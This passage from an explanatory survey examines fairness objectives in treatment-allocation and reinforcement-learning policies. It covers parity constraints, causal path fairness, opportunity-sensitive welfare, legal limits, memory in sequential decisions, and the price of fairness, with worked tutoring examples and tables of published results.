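| Maximise the mean without using gender | 28.8% | 28.5% | 28.6% |
| The same, with women gaining at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% | 28.3% |
| Frontier rule with the most equal treatment rates | 43.3% | 20.8% | 26.8% |

The third rule bans the use of gender and adds a condition meant to protect women, but both women and men do worse under it than under the first rule. This is the study's best evidence for prioritizing efficiency.

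The fourth rule is harder to defend. Compared with the first, it would put about five more of these women and 16 fewer of the men into a start-up. This makes treatment rates more equal but widens the gap in outcomes, which already favours women, from about 10 points to more than 22. The method gave women's average gain a weight of 0.924, so one woman's gain counts about 34 times as much as one man's. That figure is not precise, because a range of weights can lead to the same rule, but an official would struggle to justify anything close to it. The estimates are also based on fewer than 90 women and have no confidence intervals. When the rules used interview scores and school rank instead, the frontier rule with the most equal treatment rates gave the same results as the mean-maximising one.

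Once Viviano and Bradic have removed the dominated rules, they give fairness absolute priority, so Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies here too. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* instead maximises the mean subject to a fairness condition, which may leave one group worse off to make the rule fairer. A planner who thinks equality has value in itself, as telic egalitarians do, could prefer that. For health or schooling, Viviano and Bradic's first step seems right, but the last step needs a limit on how much benefit the planner may give up for a small improvement in fairness.

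### Equal treatment and equal outcomes together

Can a rule equalise both treatment and outcomes? Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, answer this for people who share the same recorded characteristics but belong to different groups. Suppose everyone with those characteristics has the same chance q of treatment. Let D₁ be the difference between the groups' average outcomes with treatment and D₀ the difference without it. The outcomes are equal if

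q · D₁ + (1 − q) · D₀ = 0

A chance between 0 and 1 solves this only if D₁ and D₀ have opposite signs, meaning one group is ahead without treatment and the other is ahead with it, or if at least one of them is zero, meaning the groups are tied in that case. In the school, group A is ahead by 30 points without tutoring and by 34 with it, so no rule can do both.

Equal outcomes alone are easier to achieve because the groups' treatment rates can differ. If treatment helps both groups, equal outcomes require the group behind to do at least as well with treatment as the group ahead does without it, so Group B would have to reach 70 with treatment.

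Even when both kinds of parity are possible, the result may be bad. Suppose tutoring raised group A from 70 to 80 and group B from 40 to 90, and there were places for everyone. Then D₀ is 30 and D₁ is −10, so q is 0.75 and both groups average 77.5. But tutoring everyone would raise the averages to 80 and 90. Satisfying both kinds of parity therefore means denying tutoring to a quarter of the students, all of whom would have gained from it.

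Bian and colleagues' method would choose that rule. It first finds the rules with the best trade-offs between the two kinds of fairness, then picks the one with the highest mean. If a rule that is fair in both ways exists, it is the only candidate left at the second step. Viviano and Bradic's method would never choose that rule, because it discards dominated rules first.

Exact parity is rare in real data, so the method searches for a compromise. Bian and colleagues measure unfairness as the average squared difference between the groups in either the chance of treatment or the expected outcome. One application uses the same entrepreneurship data, with up to 179 places.

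| Rule | Estimated share in a start-up | Treatment unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the mean | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Double fairness | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Treatment fairness only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Outcome fairness only | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

For a rule without lotteries, a treatment unfairness of 0.68 would mean that changing a finalist's gender changed the decision in 68% of cases. The double-fairness rule removes most of this unfairness with almost no loss in the outcome, but removing the rest lowers the outcome by a third. This suggests that a planner should ask for approximate parity, though again the sample is small. Without a cap on places, the best rule admitted everyone, which made treatment exactly equal.

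The other application covers 18,276 Belgian motor-insurance customers, whom the insurer classifies as high or low risk. Compared with the revenue-maximising rule, the double-fairness rule lowers treatment unfairness between women and men from 0.33 to 0.03 and outcome unfairness from 1.14 to 0.18. The insurer's estimated value falls from −9.38 to −10.16. These results are weaker evidence about real insurance because the data contain no premiums. Bian and colleagues generated premiums from predicted risk and then adjusted them for coverage and gender, which may have created some of the unfairness that their method removed.

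### Fair and unfair paths

Parity conditions compare rates between groups without accounting for why they differ. To account for the causes, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, draw a diagram of which variables affect which others. Policy makers, lawyers or the public then decide which paths from group membership to the decision or the outcome are unacceptable.

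One example is a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide whether to send a caseworker. Race should have no direct effect on that decision, but an indirect effect through factors that really predict abuse may be acceptable. To measure the direct effect, an analyst compares the decision for a family with the decision the same family would have received if its race had been different and those factors had stayed the same.

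Nabi and colleagues then find the "fair world", which is the probability distribution with zero unacceptable effects that is closest to the real one. They choose the best rule for that world. Real callers come from the unfair world, so the rule cannot rely on their recorded race or on the characteristics along the acceptable paths. It averages over these or replaces them with values drawn from the fair world.

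Constraining decisions to be fair between groups loses information. In a simulated two-stage problem, the average outcome was 4.82 under the existing decisions. One learning method raised it to 7.22 without fairness constraints and 6.10 with them, and another raised it to 7.62 and 6.27. For both methods, the constraints reduced the improvement by almost half.

Nabi and colleagues also analysed 5,278 defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They had to invent a utility function, in which θ sets how bad it is to release someone who reoffends. For most values of θ, the fair rule narrowed the racial gap in detention but did not close it, partly because it allowed race to influence detention through prior convictions. Both the fair and the unconstrained rule detained fewer people than the courts did when θ was between 2 and 3, and more when θ was above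 3.

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection. They prove that common causal definitions of fairness almost always lead to dominated rules. In their example, a college cares about how many students graduate and how many come from an underrepresented group. For almost any applicant pool, some other admissions rule does better on both aims than a rule that meets the fairness definition, however decision makers weigh the two.

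One of the definitions requires admission rates to be equal across groups both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. An efficient rule sets one cutoff for each group. With two groups, equalising rates among applicants who would graduate means that one cutoff determines the other, and the number of places then determines both. These cutoffs can equalise rates among the remaining applicants only by coincidence.

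Path-based fairness can be even more restrictive. Suppose the college sees only race and test scores, and race must not affect admission through the score. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Had their race been different, they might have had any of a range of scores, and their chance must equal the average of the chances that go with those scores. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it is the maximum. Applied to all applicants, this means that everyone must have the same chance of admission, whatever their score. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by score. (The result does not hold if changing race would shift every score by the same amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such cases are exceptional.)

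Here "dominated" refers to the preferences of decision makers who value graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to affect admission through access to test preparation does not share those preferences and may accept the loss. But many people support these definitions because they expect them to help disadvantaged applicants. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' simulation of 100,000 applicants, each definition led to fewer graduates and fewer students from the target group than the college could have had.

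### The worst-off group and equality of opportunity

The school can apply maximin over groups by setting a common floor on the groups' averages and raising it as high as any rule can meet for every group. The Lagrange multiplier on each group's floor constraint is never negative, so a gain to a better-off group may count for nothing but never counts against a rule. Maximin therefore never requires the school to leave its ten spare places empty.

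The fairness constraint can still lower the mean substantially. Suppose again that tutoring raised group B from 40 to 90, but there were only 50 places. The mean-maximising rule would tutor all of group B and ten students from group A, giving averages of 71.7 for group A and 90 for group B. Group A would then have the lower average, so maximin would move places to it until both groups averaged 73.8. Group A would gain about 2 points, group B would lose 16 and the school's mean would fall from 79.0 to 73.8.

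Equality of opportunity limits the comparison to groups that share circumstances such as parental income. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, derive an objective for this:

V = −(1/θ) · ln Σ q_s · e^(−θU_s)

Here q_s is the share of people with circumstances s, U_s is their average utility, and θ measures aversion to unequal opportunity. As θ approaches zero, V becomes average utility. As θ grows, V approaches maximin over groups.

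Wienand and colleagues describe a society in which half the people earn $1 and half earn $2. Rich parents raised 20% of the people, and 90% of that group earn $2, compared with 40% of everyone else. If utility is the logarithm of income, as their axioms imply, a utilitarian would judge this society as good as one in which everyone earned $1.41, whether or not parents made a difference. At θ = 5, the society's value under V is only $1.37, and a small gain in utility counts 5.7 times as much for someone with poor parents as for someone with rich ones.

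The choice of θ can reverse a judgement. In the United States, children's incomes depended considerably more on their parents' incomes for people born in the 1960s than for those born in the 1950s. Wienand and colleagues find no corresponding fall in welfare if θ is low but plausible. When they compared birth cohorts and regions over a range of θ values, few rankings held for every value.

### What the law allows

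Group-specific cutoffs may be optimal, but the law often forbids them. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Government bodies that classify people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few programmes can.

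European Union law also prohibits treating people less favourably because of race or ethnic origin in fields including employment, education and health care. However, the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 lets member states adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantage. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers set premiums by sex, so a Belgian insurer could no longer adjust new premiums for gender as Bian and colleagues did.

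The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bans collecting or otherwise processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Without such data, an organisation may be unable to tell whether its rule satisfies any of the conditions in this section.

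None of these provisions stops a school from setting different cutoffs by household income. Where they do apply, Viviano and Bradic's method removes the forbidden rules before it looks for the frontier. The entrepreneurship results show that this can leave women with worse outcomes than a rule that uses gender.

US employment law also covers rules that never mention a protected group. An employer may be liable if it uses a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group and refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer people. Wilms and Heitz suggest using the frontier to check whether such an alternative exists. An auditor needs only the distribution of predicted success in each group to locate the frontier, not the organisation's own model.

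Removing group membership from the data does not guarantee a common cutoff. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing algorithm that tries to predict accurately whether adults earn more than $50,000 while selecting similar shares of each group. It had no access to group membership, but as the fairness requirement tightened, it used a lower cutoff for one group and a higher one for the other, apparently because other characteristics revealed which group people belonged to. Wilms and Heitz ask, without answering, whether the law should treat such a system like one with explicit group cutoffs.

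## Do these objectives still work when decisions come in stages?

The school in the earlier sections fills its places once, but many services make decisions repeatedly. A clinic changes a patient's drug after seeing how the first one worked, and a tutoring programme chooses whom to help each day. Some objectives extend easily to such problems, while others require the planner to keep track of what everyone has already received.

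### Solving the last stage first

Suppose a school plans two terms for a student who scores 40. In the autumn, the student can take a basics course, which adds 2 points, or supported AI tutoring, which adds 6. In the spring, the student can take an advanced course or a revision course, and the effect of each depends on what the student did in the autumn. The table shows the final scores.

| | Advanced course in spring | Revision course in spring |
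|---|---|---|
| Basics in autumn | 54 | 45 |
| Tutoring in autumn | 47 | 50 |

A school that looked only at the current term would choose tutoring in the autumn and finish on 50. *Backward induction* avoids this by starting with the last decision. After basics, the best spring choice is the advanced course (54), and after tutoring it is revision (50). The school then compares the autumn options, assuming it will make the best choice in the spring, and picks basics. If there are more terms, it works back one term at a time to the first.

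When effects are uncertain, the school uses the expected final score given the student's history. *Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Assignment Rules under Policy Constraints* (Sakaguchi, 2022) defines that history as all past treatments, past outcomes and recorded characteristics.

The method works just as well if the school transforms each final score to favour the worse off, because it can still plan for one student at a time. If the outcome is a total, such as earnings over several years, the best choice may depend on how much a person has earned so far, which is already part of that person's own history.

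Backward induction can miss the best permitted plan when the rule is restricted. Suppose all students must take the same spring course, and the school learns from a trial in which nine in ten students took tutoring in the autumn. Averaged over these students, revision adds 3.9 points and the advanced course adds 2.1. Backward induction therefore chooses revision for the spring and then tutoring for the autumn, which reaches 50 points. The best permitted plan, basics followed by the advanced course, reaches 54. Sakaguchi's guarantee that backward estimation finds the best permitted rule holds only if the permitted rules for later stages include the ideal ones. The alternative is to search over all stages at once, which takes more computation.

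### Who has already had a turn

Suppose a tutoring programme has two students and one place a day for two days. Student A gains 3 points for each day of tutoring received, and student B gains 2.

To maximise the sum, backward induction gives A the second day, because 3 is more than 2 whatever happened on the first day. It gives A the first day for the same reason, for a total of 6. Under maximin applied to the students' totals, each student should get one day. They end up with 3 and 2, for a total of 5.

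Backward induction cannot find this plan if it uses only the day to choose, because the best choice on day two depends on day one: the second place should go to whichever of A and B did not get the first. Weng (2019) made the general point in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes backward induction, cannot be used directly with welfare functions that are not simple sums.

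The programme could still write a timetable in advance, with A on Monday and B on Tuesday, but this fails once chance plays a part. Suppose only one student is free on Monday, and it is equally likely to be A or B. A policy that has no record on Tuesday of who came on Monday will leave someone with nothing half the time, so the lower of the two totals averages 1. If the policy has that record, the lower total is always 2.

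The fix is to add each person's accumulated benefits to the *state*, the information the policy uses to choose. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Gini welfare. If two people have totals of 10 and 2 and the next decision can give either of them one more unit, it should go to the person with 2. If their totals were swapped, it should go to the other person.

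They then credit each decision with the welfare it adds,

W(R + r) − W(R)

where R is the list of totals so far and r is what the decision adds to it. Over the whole course these credits sum to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. In the two-day example under maximin, the first day earns no credit whoever gets the place, and the second earns 2 if the place goes to the other student. The objective is a sum over decisions again, so backward induction works.

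Having the right state does not guarantee a fair policy, however. Siddique and colleagues used accumulated totals to adjust policies that other algorithms had already trained to maximise the sum. In a simulation with several crops, one such policy earned 700 in total and 0.01 from the worst crop. The adjusted version earned 804 and 0.03. A policy that the same algorithm trained on Gini welfare from the start earned only 483, but 52 from the worst crop. The adjustment multiplies the original policy's probabilities, so an action that the original policy almost never takes tends to stay rare. (With two other algorithms, even training on Gini welfare left the worst crop with almost nothing.)

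### What memory costs

A larger state makes the problem harder to solve. Suppose each student can gain 0 or 1 point a day for 30 days. Each total has 31 possible values, which gives 961 combinations for two students and 28.6 million for five. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, prove that for totals on a grid, the number of values per person grows in proportion to time and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people.

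They propose giving past benefits less weight over time. Each day the policy multiplies a person's recorded total by a factor γ below 1 and then adds the new benefit. However long the programme runs, the total cannot exceed the largest daily benefit divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, for example, the limit is ten times the largest daily benefit.

Kumar and Yeoh also defend fading on grounds of fairness. If Alice uses a service alone for ten days before Bob joins, a policy with perfect memory may serve only Bob until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. They add that people tend to give distant events less weight when they judge fairness. But with γ = 0.9, both benefits and deprivation from 30 days ago count for only 4% of their original value, which seems wrong for a student who missed a month of tutoring. Recording only what each person received since both were present would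 avoid penalizing Alice for her earlier use without erasing real deprivation, though it would not keep the state small.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that if a policy depends on accumulated benefits, someone has to keep measuring those benefits after training ends. A school using such a policy would have to keep testing its students, not just record who attended.

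In their example, a risky first step gives 4 units to one of two people at random, and the next step can give 4 to either. If the organisation measures who benefited first, the policy can give the next 4 units to the other person, and the lower total is always 4. Without that measurement, the same person may receive both amounts, and the lower total averages 2. A safe alternative gives both people 3. So the risky step is best if the organisation will measure benefits, and the safe one is best if it won't. An organisation that trains its policy with full measurements and then substitutes predicted averages gets the worst of these results, an average of 2. Vamplew and Foale recommend training with the predictions from the start if measurements will not be available later.

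### Realised totals or expected totals

When chance affects the totals, "maximise long-run welfare" can mean two things. It can mean maximising the *expected welfare of realised totals*, E[W(R)], which is calculated by scoring the totals in each possible outcome and averaging the scores. It can also mean maximising the *welfare of expected totals*, W(E[R]), which is calculated by averaging each person's total across outcomes and then scoring those averages.

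In the two-day example under maximin, alternating gives totals of 3 and 2 for certain, so it scores 2 on both measures. If the programme instead draws lots each day, with a 40% chance for A and 60% for B, each student's expected total is 2.4, so the welfare of expected totals rises to 2.4. But 52% of the time one student gets both days and the other gets nothing, so the expected welfare of realised totals falls to 0.96.

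Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prefer realised totals because a policy can look fair on average and be unfair every time someone uses it. Siddique and colleagues argue instead that only the welfare of expected totals properly guarantees fair treatment. But their credits add up to the expected welfare of realised totals, so their proof supports the objective they reject.

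Vamplew and Foale argue that the choice depends on the application. Expected totals suit a policy that will run many times and is judged on the balance over all the runs, while realised totals suit cases where each run matters by itself. A student goes through a school year once, which favours realised totals unless the planner agrees with Diamond that a fair chance has value of its own. Expected and realised totals also differ less when decisions are small and frequent. If the daily lottery ran for 200 days, each student's expected total would be 240 points, and A's realised total would usually fall between about 200 and 280.

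Expected totals are much easier to optimise. For each day, situation and action, let q be the probability that the situation arises on that day and the policy takes that action. Each expected total is a sum of these probabilities multiplied by benefits, so it is linear in q. The chance of being in a situation today must also equal the chance of reaching it from yesterday's situations and actions, which is a linear condition on q. Maximising a concave welfare function under linear conditions is a *convex programme*, which standard software can solve efficiently. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) optimises maximin, Gini and Nash welfare over these probabilities.

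The two-day problem reduces to one unknown, x, the expected number of days that go to A. The expected totals, 3x and 2(2 − x), are equal at x = 0.8. The planner turns a solution into a policy by dividing each q by the probability of its situation, which gives the chance of taking each action in that situation. The policy needs no record of past benefits, but it often has to randomise.

### Nash welfare and the value of memory

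*Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of people's benefits, which is the nth root of the product of all n benefits. When outcomes are certain, it ranks them the same way as the Atkinson objective with θ = 1, applied to benefits. In the two-day example, the product of expected totals, 3x · 2(2 − x), is largest at x = 1, so each student gets one day. Recording B's gains in different units would not change this allocation.

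Mandal and Gan prove that only Nash welfare, or a measure that ranks policies identically, satisfies four axioms. The measure must rank a policy higher if it helps someone and hurts nobody, treat people interchangeably and vary continuously. Its rankings must also depend, roughly, only on the ratios between a person's benefits under different policies. Gini welfare fails this ratio axiom, and maximin fails both it and the first axiom. The ratio axiom is the controversial one. It makes a rise from 1 to 2 for one person as important as a rise from 50 to 100 for another. A planner who wants stronger priority for the worse off than θ = 1 provides has no reason to accept it.

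Nash welfare is also zero whenever anyone gains nothing. If the school from the earlier sections applied it to realised gains, every way of giving 50 places to 100 students would score zero, because at least 50 students would gain nothing. If the school applied it to expected gains, the highest score would go to a lottery that gives every student the same chance of a place, whether they would gain 10 points or 6.

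Because of this sensitivity, a policy without memory of earlier steps can do much worse than one with it. Fan, Peng and colleagues construct a case in which one of n people, chosen at random, first receives one unit. The policy must then leave out one person and give one unit to everyone else. A policy with memory leaves out the person who already has a unit, so everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A memoryless policy leaves out the right person with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody ends with nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so the memoryless policy's expected Nash welfare is 1/n. With 100 people, that is 1% of what the policy with memory achieves.

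That worst case depends on someone ending up with zero. If everyone had started with one unit, a wrong choice among 100 people would leave one person with 3 units, one with 1 and the rest with 2, and Nash welfare would be 1.994 instead of 2. The sum of benefits is the same with or without memory. Memory therefore helps most when the objective penalizes low benefits heavily and some people may otherwise get nothing.

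Even when a policy can use memory, the best one may be too hard to compute. Fan, Peng and colleagues prove, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare of realised totals in every problem. This holds even without randomness, because the problem includes dividing indivisible goods among people as a special case. Their learning method picks the action that maximises the welfare of past and predicted future benefits combined. In a simulated taxi service, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the alternatives they tested. The best fixed weighting of passengers' routes did worst because it always neglected some routes.

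These methods mostly learn by trying actions out (*reinforcement learning*). But a school or clinic may have only past records, and *FairDICE* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on optimising such objectives directly from a fixed dataset.

### Parity over the whole course

Fairness constraints between groups raise similar problems. Suppose A and B now stand for two groups, and the programme must give them equal expected gains over the two days. As in the one-stage problem, the planner can use a multiplier m to reweight the groups' gains, multiplying A's by 1 − m and B's by 1 + m. For any m, the objective is a weighted sum, which the planner can maximise by backward induction. The planner then adjusts m until the groups' gains are equal.

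In the example, a day for A is worth 3(1 − m) and a day for B is worth 2(1 + m). If m is below 0.2, A gets both days, and if it is above 0.2, B does. At exactly 0.2, a day is worth 2.4 for either person, so backward induction doesn't determine who gets it. No value of m makes a policy with equal gains the only optimal one. Equal gains require a lottery, because without one the total gains for A and B can only be 6 and 0, 3 and 2, or 0 and 4. The planner has to break the tie at random, giving each day to A with probability 40%.

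Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, prove that parity between groups can require randomising. In their example, one group's average benefit is ½ whatever the planner decides, and a single decision gives the other group either 0 or 1, so only a fair coin toss makes their expected benefits equal. When a person's group never changes, parity over the whole course of decisions adds one linear condition on the probabilities q, so the planner can solve directly for the best policy, including any lotteries it uses.

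A similar method makes backward induction work for the average outcome of the worst-off fraction of a population. This objective becomes additive once the planner fixes a cutoff level. The planner then uses backward induction to solve the problem for each candidate level and keeps the level that gives the best result.

Wen and colleagues also simulated a bank that makes repeated loan decisions, where a refusal lowers an applicant's chance of repaying later. The bank had to keep the groups' rates of loan offers within 0.10 of each other.

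| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap in loan rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, no parity requirement | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Parity, assuming applicants never change | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Parity, allowing for the effects of refusals | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Parity however applicants might change | 10.00 | 0 |

The policy that assumed applicants never change missed the target, although it had the same parity requirement. Wen and colleagues chose several settings by hand, including how much a refusal hurts, so the size of the miss is weak evidence about real banks.

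### Parity at every step

An allocation can give everyone the same total and still treat them unequally for long periods. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one plan, the first country receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, and the second country receives the same over the next two. In the other, each country receives 10,000 doses every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but in the first plan one country waits two months for its first dose.

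Alamdari and colleagues distinguish *long-term fairness*, assessed only at the end, from *periodic fairness*, assessed at regular intervals, and *anytime fairness*, assessed after every decision. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm accounted for earlier deliveries.

Part of the argument for frequent checks is an argument for measuring benefits properly. A dose in January prevents more illness than one in March, so a planner who counted illness instead of doses would see that the countries benefited unequally, even without frequent checks. The order in which students are tutored before a single final exam may matter much less.

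Requiring equal chances at every step also does not ensure equal shares overall. If the two-day programme tosses a fair coin each morning, both students have a 50% chance every day, but half the time one of them gets both places. Alternating from a fixed start gives each student one place, but their chances on each day are unequal. The programme can give each student one place and equal daily chances, as judged before the toss, by tossing a coin on the first day and giving the second place to the loser. This again requires memory, here of who won the toss.

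Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, look for the policy that earns the highest long-run reward while approving two groups at equal rates at each step. Their decision maker sees applicants' features but not whether they are qualified. This problem belongs to a class that is generally hard to solve exactly, so they use approximations. The difficulty seems to come from the hidden qualifications, because parity at each step would add only linear constraints if the decision maker could observe them.

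### Budgets spent over time

A budget also links decisions over time, because a place used today is not available tomorrow. Suppose a programme has one place left and one applicant arrives each day, equally likely to gain 10 points or 6 from it. On the last day the programme should accept anyone, for an expected gain of 8. Keeping the place on the day before is therefore worth 8, so the programme should accept an applicant who would gain 10 and turn away one who would gain 6. This makes the expected gain with two days left 9, which is the cutoff when three days are left.

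When people arrive one after another, the cutoff from the one-stage problem changes with the time and money left. In *Dynamically Optimal Treatment Allocation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Adusumilli, Geiecke and Schilter (2020) estimate such rules from past data. A fixed rule that balances the budget only on average can run out of money early or leave some unspent. In simulations based on the US job-training study that Kitagawa and Tetenov used, the adaptive rule achieved about a quarter more welfare than a fixed one.

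This gain comes with unfairness that the mean objective does not measure. On Monday the programme turns away an applicant who would gain 6 points, and on Friday it accepts an identical one. Adusumilli and colleagues suggest that a planner may want the rule to change slowly, so that people have less reason to time their arrival. Slower change would also reduce the difference in how the programme treats applicants with equal claims.

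Prioritarian objectives fit the same method, and the state still includes only the remaining budget and time. With Gini welfare, the value of giving an applicant a place today depends on where they rank among everyone the programme has already served or turned away, and on those who have yet to arrive, so the state must also include the whole distribution of outcomes so far.

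## How much average benefit is given up?

A fairer objective sometimes gives up no average benefit. Suppose the school has a place for everyone, and tutoring gives every type of student at least as good a chance of scoring above any given mark as they would have without it. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. Some students may still do worse with tutoring, as long as the distribution of scores for their type is no worse. Tutoring everyone then makes the share of students above every mark as large as possible, so it does at least as well as any other rule on the mean, the average logarithm, Gini welfare, every percentile and the number of passes.

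These objectives can disagree when places are scarce or when treatment helps some people and harms others. Scarcity does not always make them disagree. If group B gained more from treatment, maximizing the mean would also put group B first, and the conflict can disappear when outcomes are yes/no.

A parity constraint can reduce the average benefit even when there is room for everyone. Tutoring all 100 students would widen the gap between the groups from 30 points to 34. If the gap may not grow, the school can tutor all of group B but only 36 students in group A. The mean is then 64.0 instead of 66.4, so levelling down gives up 29% of the possible benefit.

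Medical screening is a more realistic case. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in a US health survey. Because screening takes patients' time and money, they assumed it is worthwhile only above a 1.5% risk. That cutoff would screen 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen 85% of each group instead, a clinic would have to lower the cutoff to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then get a test that is not worthwhile for them, while some Asian patients would miss a worthwhile one. Since tests are not scarce here, screening fewer Asian patients does not help white patients, and both groups end up worse off.

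### A loss of 2.5% or of 32%

The *price of fairness* is the share of the best attainable total or average that a planner loses by adopting a fairness objective. It depends heavily on what counts as the total. Serving group B first lowers the school's mean score from 63.0 to 61.4, a loss of 1.6 points, or 2.5% of the mean. But the students would have averaged 58.0 without tutoring, so tutoring can raise the mean by at most 5.0 points, and the loss is 32% of that gain.

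The table gives both figures for rules from earlier sections.

| Rule | Places, A / B | School mean | Loss as share of mean | Loss as share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the mean | 50 / 0 | 63.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25th percentile of at least 45 | 34 / 16 | 62.4 | 1.0% | 13% |
| Equal treatment rates | 30 / 20 | 62.2 | 1.3% | 16% |
| Equal average gains | 23.7 / 26.3 | 61.9 | 1.7% | 21% |
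| Worst-off quarter averages at least 45 | 14 / 36 | 61.6 | 2.3% | 29% |
| Group B first (Gini, or maximin with ties broken) | 10 / 40 | 61.4 | 2.5% | 32% |
| Smallest gap in final scores | 0 / 40 | 60.4 | 4.1% | 52% |

The loss as a share of the benefit is usually the better measure, because no rule can change what people would have without the programme. If the examiners added 100 points to every score, the loss from serving group B first would fall to 1% of the mean score but remain 32% of the benefit.

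The same pattern appears in the US job-training data. Under Kitagawa and Tetenov's rule for maximising Gini welfare, average earnings were $184 lower than under the rule that maximises average earnings. That is 1.1% of earnings but 14% of what the earnings-maximising rule added. These figures exclude the cost of training, which was $774 per trainee. The share of applicants trained is 15 percentage points lower under the Gini rule, which saves about $116 per applicant and reduces the net loss to about $68.

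Neither percentage shows how much one group gains relative to what the other loses. In the school, group A loses 400 points so that group B can gain 240, or about 1.7 points lost for every point gained. Under the rule that Fan, Qi and Xu designed for the worst-off quarter of the job-training applicants, the other three quarters together lose about $47 for each dollar that the worst-off quarter gains.

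### How large can the loss be?

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) asked how large the loss can be in a very general class of allocation problems. They measured each person's benefit from zero, so their percentages are shares of the benefit. They allowed the planner to mix allocations, for instance by lottery or by dividing the resource.

They studied two objectives. *Proportional fairness* maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's benefits, which amounts to maximising Nash welfare. Their version of maximin compares each person's benefit with the most that person could get if the planner cared about nobody else, and makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. If that maximum is the same for all n people, the loss is at most

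- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin

Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) found the exact worst cases in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*. For two people, the worst loss under proportional fairness is 6.7%, not the 8.6% derived in 2011, because that derivation in effect let one person have two different costs in the same calculation. The 2011 formula is exact when the number of people is a square number, such as 100, and the maximin formula was already exact.

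| Largest possible loss | 2 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | 8.6% | 81% |
| Proportional fairness, 2023 bound | 6.7% | 81% |
| Maximin, both papers | 11.1% | 96.1% |
| Either objective, maximum benefits may differ (2023) | just under 50% | just under 99% |

An example shows where the 96% comes from. Suppose the full benefit of 1 costs a hundredth of the budget for each of 50 people and the whole budget for each of another 50. To maximise the total benefit, the planner helps everyone in the first group and spends what is left on one person in the second, which gives 50.5. Maximin requires equal benefits, so nearly all the money goes to the second group and everyone gets about 0.02. The total is then about 2, or 96% less.

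The loss can be even larger when people's maximum benefits differ. In the worst case, one person could gain a great deal from the resource and 99 others could gain almost nothing. Under both objectives, each person then gets about a hundredth of it, and 99% of the possible benefit is lost.

Few real problems look like this. In the school, every place costs the same, and the gains are 10 and 6. Both objectives, applied to expected gains, lead to a lottery over the whole school, which loses 16% of the benefit. The worst-case formula for 100 people with those maximum gains gives a loss of 96.7%. Cao and colleagues also cite a 2014 study of kidney exchange by Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, who found that fairness caused only a small loss in the standard model. The bounds show planners that fairness can cause large losses when costs or benefits differ widely, but they give little indication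 of the likely loss in a particular programme.

Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, looked at typical cases instead. They drew each person's value for each indivisible item independently at random from the same distribution. If extremely high values are rare enough, the share of total benefit lost under maximin tends to zero as the numbers of people and items grow together. It also tends to zero as the number of items grows while the number of people stays fixed.

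Suppose there are 100 people and 100 items, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. By Glazner and Leshem's formula, the worst-off person's benefit under maximin is roughly 1 − ln(100)/100, or 0.95. No item is worth more than 1 to anyone, so maximin gives up at most about 5% of the average benefit. The loss is small because, with so many items, almost everyone can have one they value highly.

This is reassuring for problems such as matching students to tutors, where people want different things, but it doesn't help much with the school's problem, where all the places are alike and group B gains less from any of them. The values in that problem are not independent, and adding students and places in the same proportions would not change the loss.

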